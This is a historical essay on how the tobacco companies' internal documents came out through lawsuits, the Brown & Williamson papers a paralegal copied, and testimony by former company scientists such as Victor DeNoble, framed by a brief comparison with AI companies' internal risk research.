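# Leaks and lawsuits: how the tobacco industry's internal documents became public, and what that implies for AI companies

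## How tobacco companies kept their files secret until 1994

The tobacco industry documents are the internal papers of the large cigarette companies, such as research reports, memos, marketing plans, and letters between executives and their lawyers. From the 1950s the companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking harmful, while some of their scientists and lawyers wrote the opposite in private. Almost none of these papers left company files before the 1980s, but tens of millions of pages are now public.

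The tobacco industry's internal documents became public by two routes. In insider disclosure, an employee, former employee or contractor reveals company information through documents or testimony without the company's consent. In compelled disclosure, a court, legislature, regulator or statute forces the information out. AI companies also hold internal research on the risks of their products, and outsiders can learn of it by the same two routes.

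The main American companies were Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson (part of the British group BAT), American Tobacco, Lorillard and Liggett. In 1954 several manufacturers set up a joint research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised that independent scientists would study smoking and health and that the public would hear the results. Smokers began suing that year. Courts could therefore demand the companies' files, but most of those files did not become public for another forty years.

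### The legal rules

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In 1988, Susan Haines, who was suing over the death of a smoker named Peter Rossi, used discovery to demand papers about certain Council research projects. The companies said they had produced more than 2,000 documents and withheld about 1,500, according to the appeals court's ruling in her case, *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc* (Aldisert, 1992).

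A protective order is a court order that keeps documents produced in discovery confidential between the parties. H. Lee Sarokin, the federal trial judge in New Jersey who heard Haines's suit and several like it, reviewed one early on. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group Inc*, Sarokin (1985) described the order as letting a smoker's lawyers use the documents they received only for that case, and requiring them to return or destroy the documents after trial.

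Attorney-client privilege covers what clients and lawyers tell each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. Courts protect it so that clients will tell their lawyers everything, including past wrongdoing. The tobacco companies claimed it for letters in which their lawyers discussed which scientific studies the industry should fund.

Work product is material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. In *Decades of Deceit*, their account of suing the industry on behalf of the state of Minnesota, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) explain that the law protects a lawyer's opinions and strategy almost completely, but lets the other side get factual material if it shows a substantial need and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. In Haines's case, a court-appointed reviewer classed nearly all of the withheld papers as opinion and strategy, because they showed lawyers weighing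 how the research would help in future suits.

Both protections end where the client used the lawyer's help to further a crime or fraud. Sarokin (1992), in *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc*, gives two requirements for this crime-fraud exception. The client must have been committing or planning the crime or fraud when it sought advice, or have committed it afterwards, and the lawyer's help must have furthered it or been closely related to it. The exception can apply even if the lawyer was innocent. Haines argued that the companies had advertised the Council as independent when it served their defense, and that their lawyers had helped to run this deception.

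At this stage, a plaintiff needs only evidence that would support a finding of fraud if a jury believed it. The judge may also read the disputed papers in private before deciding, which requires less evidence. Getting this evidence is difficult because the best evidence of the fraud is often in the papers the plaintiff cannot see.

### The first suits, 1954 to the 1960s

Individual smokers and their families began suing after studies in the early 1950s linked cigarettes to lung cancer. They had to show that smoking had caused the illness and that the manufacturer could have foreseen it.

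The trial judge believed that *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, tried in 1960, failed at the first of these hurdles. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict, but the judge later wrote that he was sure the jurors had found the link between Lartigue's smoking and his cancer unproven. He regretted not having asked them to decide that question separately. The appeals court upheld the verdict on the ground that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable".

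Reynolds knew more than the jury did. In 1953 one of its scientists, Claude Teague, had surveyed the research on cancer and tobacco and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists toured the American companies and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer, though that report belonged to BAT, not to Reynolds. Ciresi and colleagues, writing as advocates, argue that documents like these would surely have changed the verdict. Their claim is stronger on what a manufacturer could foresee, where Teague's survey is close to decisive, than on causation. On causation, the survey mostly summarized published work that the company's experts were already disputing in court, although they would have had a harder time disputing it against a Reynolds scientist.

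In 1970 David Hardy, whose firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon defended the tobacco companies for decades, warned Brown & Williamson's general counsel that evidence that a company actually knew smoking was dangerous could support punitive damages. He wrote that the effect on judge and jury would "undoubtedly be devastating".

### Making the suits unaffordable

A second wave of suits began in the 1980s. Cigarette packs had carried health warnings since 1966, and the companies now argued that everybody knew the hazards and that smokers had chosen freely, while still denying that anyone had proved the hazards. Sarokin (1988), in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, remarked that the companies blamed a smoker for not heeding warnings that they called unproven.

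Rose Cipollone started smoking at 16 and died of lung cancer in 1984, and her husband carried on her lawsuit. Three New Jersey law firms had agreed in 1983 to bring such cases together, and they eventually brought eight. They worked on contingency, which meant they paid all the costs and would recover them only if they won.

The companies responded by making it cost more to win a case than the case could bring in. J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for Reynolds, explained the method in a memo of April 29, 1988, after plaintiffs had dropped nine cases in California. He wrote that aggressive use of discovery had made the cases very expensive for plaintiffs' lawyers, especially those who practiced alone. Crediting General Patton with the idea, he said the companies had won not by spending all of Reynolds's money but "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" (quoted in Lechner, 1993, *Haines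 v. Liggett Group, Inc*).

By the New Jersey firms' count, the companies' lawyers questioned witnesses under oath for 292 days across the eight cases, against 107 days for the plaintiffs' side. They questioned one expert for the smokers, Jeffrey Harris, for 22 days. The parties filed more than a hundred motions in *Cipollone* alone. By late 1992 the firms estimated that they had spent about $1.2 million in cash and well over $5 million in lawyers' and paralegals' time. These are the plaintiffs' figures, and the companies denied that they had been stalling. But the companies also had a firm policy of never settling. Philip Morris's general counsel said in 1988 that after almost 200 suits in five and a half years, the manufacturers had not paid anything to settle one.

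Protective orders multiplied the expense, since lawyers who could not share documents had to fight for the same ones again in each case. Sarokin called that "ludicrous" in July 1985 and rewrote the order in *Cipollone* so that the companies had to justify secrecy, rather than the plaintiff having to justify disclosure. The day before Sarokin's ruling, a judge in another suit against Liggett had refused the *Wall Street Journal*'s request to modify that case's order, according to the appeal ruling in *Public Citizen v. Liggett*. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court above Sarokin, found in 1986 that he had made two errors of law. The companies returned to that court in 1987, this time also asking for his removal, and lost.

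### What *Cipollone* brought out

The *Cipollone* plaintiffs still obtained thousands of pages of confidential documents, the first meaningful disclosure of the industry's papers. Much of the plaintiff's evidence came from the companies' own files. When that evidence closed in April 1988, Sarokin said a jury could reasonably find that the industry had planned its answer to the scientific case against smoking before it knew what the evidence would be, that companies had suppressed unwelcome results from their own research, and that lawyers had helped decide what research to do and what to release. One scientist testified that he was threatened over publishing his results. There was also evidence that the companies had held back a less dangerous cigarette because they feared that selling it would amount to an admission about the dangers of their others. Sarokin threw out the claim based on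 that cigarette because nobody could show that Mrs. Cipollone would have kept smoking it.

The jury found the evidence less persuasive than the judge had and rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims, as Stern (1993) recounts in a related case, *Smith v. RJ Reynolds Tobacco Co*. It found that Liggett had failed to warn smokers and had broken its advertised promises before 1966. But it held Mrs. Cipollone 80 percent responsible for her own illness, so her estate received nothing, and it awarded her husband $400,000. An appeals court then ordered a new trial, and in November 1992 the couple's son agreed to drop the case.

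The documents had not won the case, but other lawyers could use them, because papers that enter a trial record become public. Within days of the verdict, J.D. Lee, a lawyer in Tennessee, was planning to use them to prove a conspiracy in his own suit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cipollone case fuels other lawsuits* (1988).

### Haines and the lawyers' research projects

Under cross-examination in the *Cipollone* trial, Sheldon Sommers, a former research director of the Council, happened to mention "special projects", which the plaintiff's lawyers had never heard of. This was arguably the most valuable thing to come out of the trial. The projects were studies that the companies' lawyers helped to choose and oversee with future lawsuits in mind, and the Council had never told the public about them. Haines, whose case was pending before the same judge, asked for the papers,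 and most of the 1,500 documents that the companies withheld were lawyers' correspondence about these projects.

The court-appointed reviewer upheld the privilege for all but a handful of the documents, and a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who handles pretrial disputes) rejected her crime-fraud argument in a single sentence. Sarokin then read a selection of the documents himself. He found notes of a 1981 meeting of company lawyers in which one of them explained why they had put certain work under the lawyers' control: "We did not want it out in the open." In February 1992 he ruled that the exception applied, printed excerpts from five of the documents, and wrote that the tobacco industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation".

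Seven months later the appeals court vacated the ruling on procedural grounds. A judge reviewing a magistrate's decision on such a matter may consider only the evidence the magistrate had, and Sarokin had drawn on the *Cipollone* trial record. Aldisert approved the standard of proof that Sarokin had used, and did not find that the papers were innocent. The court also removed Sarokin from the case because his opening remarks touched on a question the jury would have to decide, which damaged the appearance of impartiality. He stepped down from *Cipollone* as well. The court regretted that the five excerpts had already been published but could not undo it. The rest of the documents remained secret.

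On November 16, 1992, two months after the reversal, Haines's lawyers asked to leave the case. Their firm, Budd Larner, had spent almost ten years on the cigarette suits without a final win. It told the court that no likely award would cover the cost of continuing, and cited its best result, the $400,000 in *Cipollone*. A Boston clearinghouse for tobacco lawyers could find nobody to take over, even though Budd Larner offered to give up any claim to its expenses. Lechner, the new judge, refused permission in January 1993. He reasoned that a firm that accepts the risk of a contingency fee cannot withdraw because the case turns out to be unprofitable, especially when the client cannot find another lawyer. A New Jersey state judge had just let the same firm and its partner withdraw from another of the eight cases, but in August 1993 Stern and two colleagues reversed that decision and sent the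 question back.

The law was largely on Haines's side, and the judge had read the documents and was appalled by them, but she still did not get them. To obtain documents through discovery, a plaintiff had to be able to afford the legal fight and then have the order upheld on appeal. An individual smoker suing the tobacco industry could rarely do both.

### What was out by 1994

The sources differ on how many pages the companies had turned over in lawsuits by then. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, counts about 1.7 million pages from the injury suits of the 1980s and virtually none from suits in the three decades before. Ciresi and colleagues, including Walburn, put the total at "several million" pages, virtually all turned over after 1981. Both articles appeared in the same law review issue, and neither gives a full breakdown that would resolve the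 difference.

On either figure, some companies had produced far more than others. Brown & Williamson had handed over 1,350 pages, Philip Morris about 140,000 and BAT none. Reynolds probably accounts for much of the rest, since the plaintiffs' lawyers in the *Smith* case had gone through more than 600,000 of its documents. Nor could anyone else necessarily read the pages that plaintiffs' lawyers received.

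Many observers thought that almost everything had already come out. The legal scholar Robert Rabin wrote in 1992 that new suits might conceivably unearth egregious evidence of a cover-up, but this seemed unlikely. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had taken some 4,000 pages from a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, and these became public in 1994. Minnesota sued the industry that August.

Page counts alone will not show whether insiders or courts did more to open the files. Seven tests matter for the comparison:

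- what was new, meaning facts that outsiders did not already have;
- volume;
- value as evidence, since a paper can persuade the public and still be inadmissible, or fail with a jury as the *Cipollone* documents did;
- speed, counted from the writing of a document to its release;
- completeness, including what a company destroyed, withheld or never wrote down;
- public access, as distinct from access for the lawyers in one case;
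- the cost to the people involved, whether a plaintiff's firm that runs out of money or an employee who risks a career and a lawsuit.

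## The Brown & Williamson papers copied by a paralegal

In 1988, the year of the *Cipollone* trial, Kentucky's largest law firm hired Merrell Williams as a paralegal at $9 an hour. The firm, Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs of Louisville, represented Brown & Williamson, and its staff were sorting thousands of company memos, cables and reports that might come up in smokers' lawsuits. Williams read boxes of these papers and marked the sensitive ones for review. *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* describes the aim as finding material "critical" to the company's legal risk.

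Williams had a doctorate in theater and had taught drama at several colleges. He was nearly broke by then. He smoked Kools, one of the company's brands.

### How the copies got out

The paralegal told the journalist Pringle (1996), in *Stealing the Truth*, that he began by taking notes at work and hiding the scraps in his socks. Later he carried documents out during his lunch hour, hidden in an old back brace under his clothes, and copied them. He took a packet of crisps to explain the rustling as he passed the guard. The firm laid him off in March 1992, and he left with a last bundle of documents in a box of personal things, which the guard did not open.

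By then Williams had tried and failed to give the papers away. In 1990 he approached a former *Washington Post* journalist and Richard Daynard, a law professor who specialized in tobacco suits. Both expected the company to sue, and Daynard warned Williams that he would go to jail. After the layoff he tried a federal prosecutor, also without success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013).

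After leaving the firm, Williams had a quintuple heart bypass, which he blamed on smoking and the stress of what he had read. *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) describes a letter that his lawyer, J. Fox DeMoisey, sent to the firm in July 1993 on behalf of an unnamed client. DeMoisey wrote that the client had copied documents and would return them, but that if the firm and the company did not settle his health claim, he would sue and immediately demand the same documents through discovery. DeMoisey proposed $750,000 for Williams and $1.75 million over time for his children.

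The firm sued Williams instead. A Kentucky judge ordered him to hand over everything he had and forbade him to disclose any of it. For months he could not discuss the documents even with his own lawyer. He returned boxes of papers but kept copies.

In 1994 Williams moved to Mississippi and gave a set of the papers to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who had made a fortune from asbestos cases and was preparing a large claim against the tobacco industry. Scruggs and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general, flew the papers to Washington in Scruggs's plane and gave them to Congressman Henry Waxman. On April 14, Waxman's subcommittee had heard the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies testify that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

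The *New York Times* published the first story on May 7, and other newspapers soon had copies. On May 12 a box of about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine well known for his tobacco research at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The sender gave only the name "Mr. Butts", a cigarette character in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. The *New York Times* reporter had seen about a tenth of the material in the box, according to *The Cigarette Papers* (Weiner, 1996), a magazine article with the same title as Glantz's later book.

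### What the company had written about nicotine

The papers date from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s and came from Brown & Williamson and its British parent, BAT. The best known is a memo of July 17, 1963 by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel. Yeaman was planning the company's response to the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, which came out the following January. After quoting research on nicotine's effects on the body, he wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

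The memo flatly admits addiction, but on cancer it only gives a pessimistic forecast. The lines after the admission list lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema as effects of smoking. *Addison Yeaman Memo*, from the American television documentary series Frontline, treats the list as Yeaman's own admission, but he introduced it as what "we will assume" the Surgeon General's committee would say, and he added that the company challenged those charges. Elsewhere in the memo, he hoped research would clear cigarette smoke but thought "the odds are greatly against success". He considered it probable that some combination of substances in smoke would turn out to promote cancer.

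In that memo, Yeaman wanted the industry to pay for large-scale cancer research, stop repeating that nothing was proven, and put a mild warning on the pack, but it did not follow his advice. He conceded that accepting responsibility for research might worsen the industry's position in lawsuits, but he thought the warning would help, since a smoker who had read it could be said to have accepted the risk.

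Two weeks earlier, however, he had sent a cable about research the company already had, including nicotine studies from the Battelle laboratory and work on a new filter by a company scientist, Robert Griffith. The cable read: "Submission Battelle or Griffith developments to Surgeon General undesirable". Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3* argues that this decision left the Surgeon General with too little information to call nicotine addictive in 1964, and notes that no Surgeon General did so until 1988. The cable is good evidence that the company chose to withhold the studies. It is harder to know whether they would have changed the 1964 report, and one decision probably doesn't explain the whole 24-year delay.

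### Research on harm, and the lawyers' part in it

From 1965 to 1978 BAT ran Janus, a secret program of biological research in Germany. Its experiments confirmed that mice developed tumors when researchers painted them with tar from tobacco smoke. A Brown & Williamson scientist wrote in 1965 that animal tests had found smoke "weakly carcinogenic", and thought the finding could matter because the industry had done the work itself.

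Executives had discussed what to admit even before Janus began. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Sought to Cull Studies as 'Deadwood'* (1994) quotes minutes of a 1962 research conference in England, where BAT's research director suggested that the company treat the link between smoking and lung cancer as proven, "because then at least we could not be any worse off". Anthony McCormick, a board member, objected that a company with responsibilities to employees, shopkeepers and farmers could not stand up and accept that its product gave people lung cancer, "whatever you might think privately".

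BAT was also trying to make a less dangerous cigarette. Its managers regarded nicotine as a beneficial drug and smoking as an efficient way to deliver it, and they hoped to remove whatever else in the smoke caused disease. Glantz (1996), in *Stubbing out the truth*, calls this a reasonable goal and describes the research behind it as extensive and honestly reported. But the work created a legal problem, because a company that told the public there was no evidence of harm could not easily explain why it was looking for the harmful ingredients.

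The papers contain much of the lawyers' response, including a 1970 letter from David Hardy. Hardy was alarmed that the minutes of another BAT conference mentioned the possibility of lung cancer and emphysema. He warned that documents seeming to admit that cigarettes cause disease "would likely be fatal to the defense".

J. Kendrick Wells, a Brown & Williamson lawyer, later tried to keep such documents out of reach. In 1979 he proposed routing incoming research reports through the law department so the company could claim them as work product. In January 1985, with smokers' suits pending, he told the head of research to clear "deadwood" from the files. Wells had marked the reports to be removed, including the Janus studies. Staff were to box them for possible shipment to England and were not to "make any notes, memos or lists". In 1986 he said he had asked the company's scientists to stop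 requesting status reports on all but the most vital projects. They would receive about half a page on each of these twice a year.

The company would not say whether it had acted on the deadwood memo, and in 1994 nobody outside it knew whether any reports had gone to England. The memo is still damaging, because a lawyer is poorly placed to judge which biological studies have lost their scientific value, and useless papers would not need to be shipped abroad without a list. Most of the lawyers' papers that Sarokin had read in *Haines* were still secret, but anyone with a copy of the leaked set could now read how one company's lawyers had hidden research.

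The papers also showed that staff used the code word "Zephyr" for cancer. In one letter, the actor Sylvester Stallone agreed to use the company's cigarettes in his films for $500,000.

### The *JAMA* articles and *The Cigarette Papers*

Glantz recruited four colleagues, with expertise in nicotine, law and science policy, to study the papers with him. They worked quietly, and reporters who obtained copies from Glantz identified their source only as "a professor". Brown & Williamson assumed the professor was Daynard and subpoenaed him. He fought the subpoena for months, partly to give the group time.

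Meanwhile, the collection grew to about 10,000 pages. Brown & Williamson released some documents to counter the press stories, Congress obtained others, and some came from the private papers of S. J. Green, a former chief scientist at BAT. These additions partly offset the problem of relying on what Williams had chosen to take.

The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) devoted nearly all of its July 19, 1995, issue to five articles by the group. Its editors sent them to eight reviewers instead of the usual three. The American Medical Association's lawyers warned that the company might sue, but the association's trustees unanimously approved publication and all signed an editorial condemning the industry. The editorial advised medical schools to refuse research money from tobacco companies, though the association itself had taken $18 million of it after 1964.

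The lead article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), infers that the companies did not sincerely doubt that smoking was addictive or harmful, because their lawyers steered scientists away from certain subjects. It argues that companies with real doubts would have had no reason to fear new research. This does not quite follow, because a company that honestly doubted the danger could still fear what a jury would make of one bad result, and Hardy dwells in his letter on how jurors would take awkward statements. The direct evidence is stronger, especially Yeaman's memo and the 1962 minutes.

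*Nicotine and addiction* (1995) covers company research and comment from 1962 to 1984. Throughout that period, employees treated nicotine's effect on the body as the reason people smoked, and the paper reports little sign of research into nicotine's taste or flavor. Officials wrote openly of addiction only in the early years. Lawyers had meanwhile been warning staff against "careless statements" that a plaintiff could use, so the officials' later silence does not show that they had changed their minds.

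Two more of the articles deal with lawyers. *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) examines how lawyers handled the company's own science. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) looks at work the industry paid for elsewhere. Lawyers and executives helped choose university projects that scientists would normally have judged. In a 1979 letter, a professor at Louisiana State University sent a tobacco company lawyer a paper meant for a leading medical journal and wrote, "I await your comments prior to submission."

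The group also wrote a book, which more than 30 commercial publishers turned down. Some editors found it dull or too technical. Others wanted it, but their lawyers advised that even a groundless suit by Brown & Williamson would be expensive to defend. The New Press, a small publisher known for controversial books, heard this from ten lawyers and concluded that a suit could put it out of business before it could win. The University of California Press published the book as *The Cigarette Papers* in May 1996. As of that September, the industry had not sued anyone over it.

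According to Cummings and Pollay, President Clinton later said the published summaries had influenced his decision to go ahead with a proposal to regulate nicotine as a drug.

### How much 4,000 pages amounted to

Williams copied about three times as many pages as Brown & Williamson had produced in all litigation before 1994, a total Ciresi and colleagues put at 1,350. Court records indicated 50 liability claims against the company in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times reached the lawyers in 49 of them, and none had obtained significant discovery. In one case, in Washington state, the company had objected that the phrase "the health consequences of cigarette smoking" was unintelligible. Another lawyer, who had abandoned his suits, first saw the Yeaman memo in 1994 and said he would have used it.

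The 4,000 leaked pages amounted to about 0.1% of the more than four million pages Brown & Williamson later produced in Minnesota's suit, and about 0.01% of the roughly 35 million pages from all the defendants.

| Brown & Williamson papers | Pages | Compared with Williams's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Produced in all lawsuits before 1994 | 1,350 | about a third |
| Copied by Williams | about 4,000 | – |
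| Produced in Minnesota's suit | over 4 million | about 1,000 times |

Page counts understate the leak's importance, though. Williams chose his 4,000 pages from boxes that the company had set aside because they might matter in court, so his selection was much more revealing than a random 4,000 pages from its files. Many were letters to and from lawyers, which the company would have withheld as privileged. Discovery did eventually reach the most famous document, the Yeaman memo, which Ciresi and colleagues cite from the papers produced in Minnesota's suit. That suit began three months after the leak, which first made the memo public after 31 years of secrecy.

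The papers came from one corporate group, so they revealed little about what Philip Morris or Reynolds knew, except where the companies had acted together. They were also one man's selection, which Brown & Williamson called biased. In May 1994 the company released studies that BAT had commissioned and said they showed nicotine was not addictive. The papers establish that the general counsel had called nicotine addictive, but not how common such statements were inside the company. The company did not deny that the papers were real, and Glantz remarked that its lawyers settled any doubt about their authenticity when they demanded that UCSF return them.

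The papers took longer to have an effect in court. In January 1995, a lawyer for a barber with lung cancer offered them as evidence in a Mississippi case, arguing that documents in a public library could not be secret, but this did not persuade the judge. In August 1996, a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a man who had smoked for 43 years. Pringle calls the papers crucial to that verdict, and Glantz, who was not neutral, also says they played a key role.

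### Whether the copies were lawful

Brown & Williamson sued to make UCSF give the papers back, but a San Francisco court ruled that the public should have access to them, according to the UCSF Library. The California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal in June 1995, and the library began putting the papers online in an archive that later grew far larger.

In Washington, the company had subpoenaed Waxman and another congressman, Ron Wyden, for their copies. *Maddox v. Williams* (Greene, 1994) blocked the subpoenas because the Constitution protects members of Congress from such demands over their legislative work. Greene added that if courts simply accepted the "stolen goods" argument, any company could hide evidence of a public danger by complaining about how it got out. On appeal, *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Merrell Williams* (Silberman, 1995) reached the same result but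 relied only on the protection for Congress. Neither decision gave Williams a right to take the papers, and Greene expressly left open how a suit between the company and Williams should end.

The industry's lawyers thought the courts had rewarded a theft. McDermott (2002), a lawyer for Reynolds, discussed the episode in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine* under the heading "Crime Does Pay". He argued that many of the documents were privileged on their face, and that no judge could make them confidential again once they were in newspapers, court filings and a library. A company spokesman said that the California decision invited people to steal documents and "launder them through the U.C.S.F. library". Weiner admired the university's stand but conceded that this was hard to argue with. The objection has force because a rule that ends the privilege when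 letters are stolen would also expose clients who have done nothing wrong. It is weaker where lawyers used the privilege to hide research, as Wells had proposed.

### What Williams paid and what he received

Williams spent more than three years as a defendant. Brown & Williamson sought over $1 million from him, and he risked jail for contempt if he refused to explain how the papers had become public. He was sure the company was following him and had bugged his house, though he offered no proof. When Pringle met him in 1996, he was living alone and being treated for depression. He described his occupation as "professional defendant". Prosecutors never charged him, and the company eventually dropped its suits against him and Scruggs.

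Scruggs also provided Williams with a $110,000 house in Ocean Springs, Mississippi, a $15,000 sailboat, and $3,000 a month for more than a year. McDermott describes the money for the house as an undocumented loan. After the company dropped its suits, Scruggs paid Williams $1.5 million in what the Los Angeles Times calls a complicated transaction.

Brown & Williamson considered the house and boat payment for stolen goods, and the 1993 settlement demand extortion. The firm pointed out that Williams had signed two confidentiality agreements, and former colleagues swore that he was a "conniving opportunist". Williams and Scruggs denied trading the papers for the house and boat. Scruggs said that Williams had done something admirable and needed help.

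The order of events partly supports Williams. He offered the papers to Daynard and the journalist in 1990, three years before he asked the company for money and well before he met Scruggs. The 1993 demand is harder to reconcile with a wish to inform the public. If Brown & Williamson had paid the $2.5 million, it would presumably have insisted on his silence, and the papers might have stayed secret until Minnesota's lawyers asked for them.

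## The company scientists who testified

The papers that Merrell Williams copied revealed little about Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company. Much of what outsiders first learned about its nicotine research came from former employees. A few also supplied documents, but their own knowledge mattered more.

Most of them talked first to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines. David Kessler, its commissioner from 1990 to 1997, opened a formal inquiry into cigarettes on February 28, 1994. The law defined a drug as an article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", so the agency had to show what the companies meant nicotine to do, and the best evidence was inside the companies. *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (Kessler, 2004) is his sworn testimony about the inquiry for the federal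 government's later suit against the industry. He led the inquiry, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

| Witness | Company | First talked to | Went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor DeNoble | Philip Morris | FDA and congressional staff, February and March 1994 | Congress, April 1994 |
| Paul Mele | Philip Morris | FDA, 1994 | Congress, 1994 |
| Jeffrey Wigand | Brown & Williamson | FDA, by June 1994 | Mississippi's lawsuit, late 1995; CBS television, February 1996 |
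| William Farone | Philip Morris | FDA, December 1993 | FDA release, March 1996 |
| Ian Uydess | Philip Morris | FDA, during the inquiry | FDA release, March 1996 |
| Jerome Rivers | Philip Morris | FDA, by early 1996 | FDA release, March 1996 |

### The rat experiments at Philip Morris

In 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a synthetic substitute for nicotine that would act on the brain the same way without straining the heart. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, DeNoble says that all of the company's nicotine research assumed people smoked mainly for nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain, and that he never heard anyone there seriously challenge this. For the first two years he could not discuss the details of his work with colleagues outside the project,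 and the rats arrived at night or very early in the morning.

To test whether a substance was rewarding, DeNoble and Mele put a rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other made a pump inject a drug into the rat's vein. If the rat pressed the second lever more often and kept pressing it, the drug counted as a "reinforcer". Government scientists used the same basic procedure to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

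Researchers had already tried this with nicotine in at least three published studies, but they had used food to get the rats to press, which made it hard to tell what the rats were working for. DeNoble's group got rats to press for nicotine without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats did not press for it after receiving a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, but they carried on after receiving one that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, so they were pressing for what nicotine did to their brains.

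The findings had limits. The study used about 18 rats, and the rats worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine. In other experiments, the group took nicotine away from rats that had received it regularly and saw no change in their behavior. At the time, scientists regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of dependence, so this result counted against calling nicotine addictive. DeNoble's manager, Jim Charles, described the result in a 1983 memo as "most important for PM and the industry". The withdrawal study was the only one that the company encouraged DeNoble to publish.

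In January 1983 Philip Morris gave DeNoble permission to submit the lever-pressing study to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it and planned to print it that September. In July, managers told him to withdraw it. On April 5, 1984, Charles praised the laboratory's work and then told DeNoble to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. When DeNoble went back the following week to open a safe, the cages and all the data were gone. In 1986 he resubmitted the paper to the journal without permission, but withdrew it again after a company lawyer threatened action.

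Congressman Henry Waxman made the study public at the end of March 1994. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive and denied suppressing the results. On April 28, two weeks after the company heads' testimony, DeNoble told Waxman's subcommittee about his experiments and the closing of the laboratory.

Philip Morris's first denial had some merit. Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine* reported that the researchers had reached the same conclusion about addiction as the Surgeon General, five years earlier. But DeNoble says the study was not meant to test whether nicotine was addictive, and at the time he wrote memos telling managers that a reinforcer is not necessarily addictive. The second denial is much harder to defend, because the journal's editor confirmed that the company had forced the author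 to withdraw the paper.

By 1994 it was already well known that nicotine was addictive. Experts told the Deseret News that the research paper would have been the first and best of its kind in 1983. The public learned from the disclosures that the largest cigarette company had done this research, kept it from being published and shut the laboratory.

### Why the laboratory closed

DeNoble says the company told him his work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He also describes what led up to the closing. In late 1982 he presented the research to executives in New York. The only question came from Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, who asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Early in 1983 several lawyers came to the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its papers. That November the company's president, Shep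 Pollack, watched the rats press for nicotine and asked whether this meant it was addicting. Fred Newman, a company lawyer, said, "Don't answer that question."

However, managers told DeNoble to expand the laboratory in January 1984, so the executives had apparently not yet decided whether to close it. On its own, DeNoble's account is a former employee's memory of what managers told him. He took no part in the decision to close the laboratory and could not know whose advice had settled it.

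In 1998, after a long fight over lawyer-client secrecy, Minnesota obtained a document that bears on the closing. Ciresi and colleagues attribute it to David Hardy's firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon. It quotes an analysis of DeNoble's published and unpublished work that Patrick Sirridge, a lawyer at the firm, had sent to Newman. The analysis warned that the research had "undesirable and dangerous implications" for the industry's positions in litigation, and concluded that doing and publishing nicotine research "seems ill-advised from a litigation point of view". A draft report by the company's outside lawyers, quoted in SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*, gives a reason, which is that DeNoble's study helped to "strengthen the adverse case of cigarette smoking as an addiction".

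The Minnesota document proves what the lawyers thought, but not that the company closed the laboratory on their advice. It says nobody had found an internal document explaining why the company dismissed DeNoble, so its claim that the lawyers' unfavorable analysis prompted the dismissal is an inference. The document's word "terminated" also simplifies what happened. DeNoble says the company offered him a much lesser job, a cash settlement, or continued pay while he looked for other work, and he chose the continued pay.

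The dates also weaken the inference. The document dates Sirridge's letter to July 1984, three months after the laboratory closed, which would be too late for it to have caused the closure. Schwartz (1999), in *Reengineering the Cigarette*, dates the analysis to the summer of 1983, when the company withdrew the paper. The earlier date would fit the document's reasoning better, but no third source settles the question. If 1984 is correct, the letter may have repeated advice the lawyers had already given in another form.

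The document shows that the company's lawyers objected to the research for the same reason DeNoble says he heard from the company, and DeNoble gives the explanation the lawyers could not find in the files. Together, the two sources make it very likely that the laboratory closed because of fear of lawsuits, although neither identifies who made the decision.

The match is not completely independent, because DeNoble gave his written testimony after the document had come out, and reports of it could have influenced his memory. His account of the suppressed paper does not have this weakness, because it rests on what the journal's editor said in 1994 and on letters from 1985 and 1986 in which the company refused him permission to publish and then threatened him.

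### What the FDA could find without insiders

The agency learned a good deal on its own, starting with patents, including some for adding nicotine to filters and cigarette paper. It then asked the Federal Trade Commission for the tar and nicotine figures the commission collected from the companies, going back to 1982. Average nicotine had risen since then while tar had fallen, although the industry said the two moved together. The commission had never checked its own data for this pattern.

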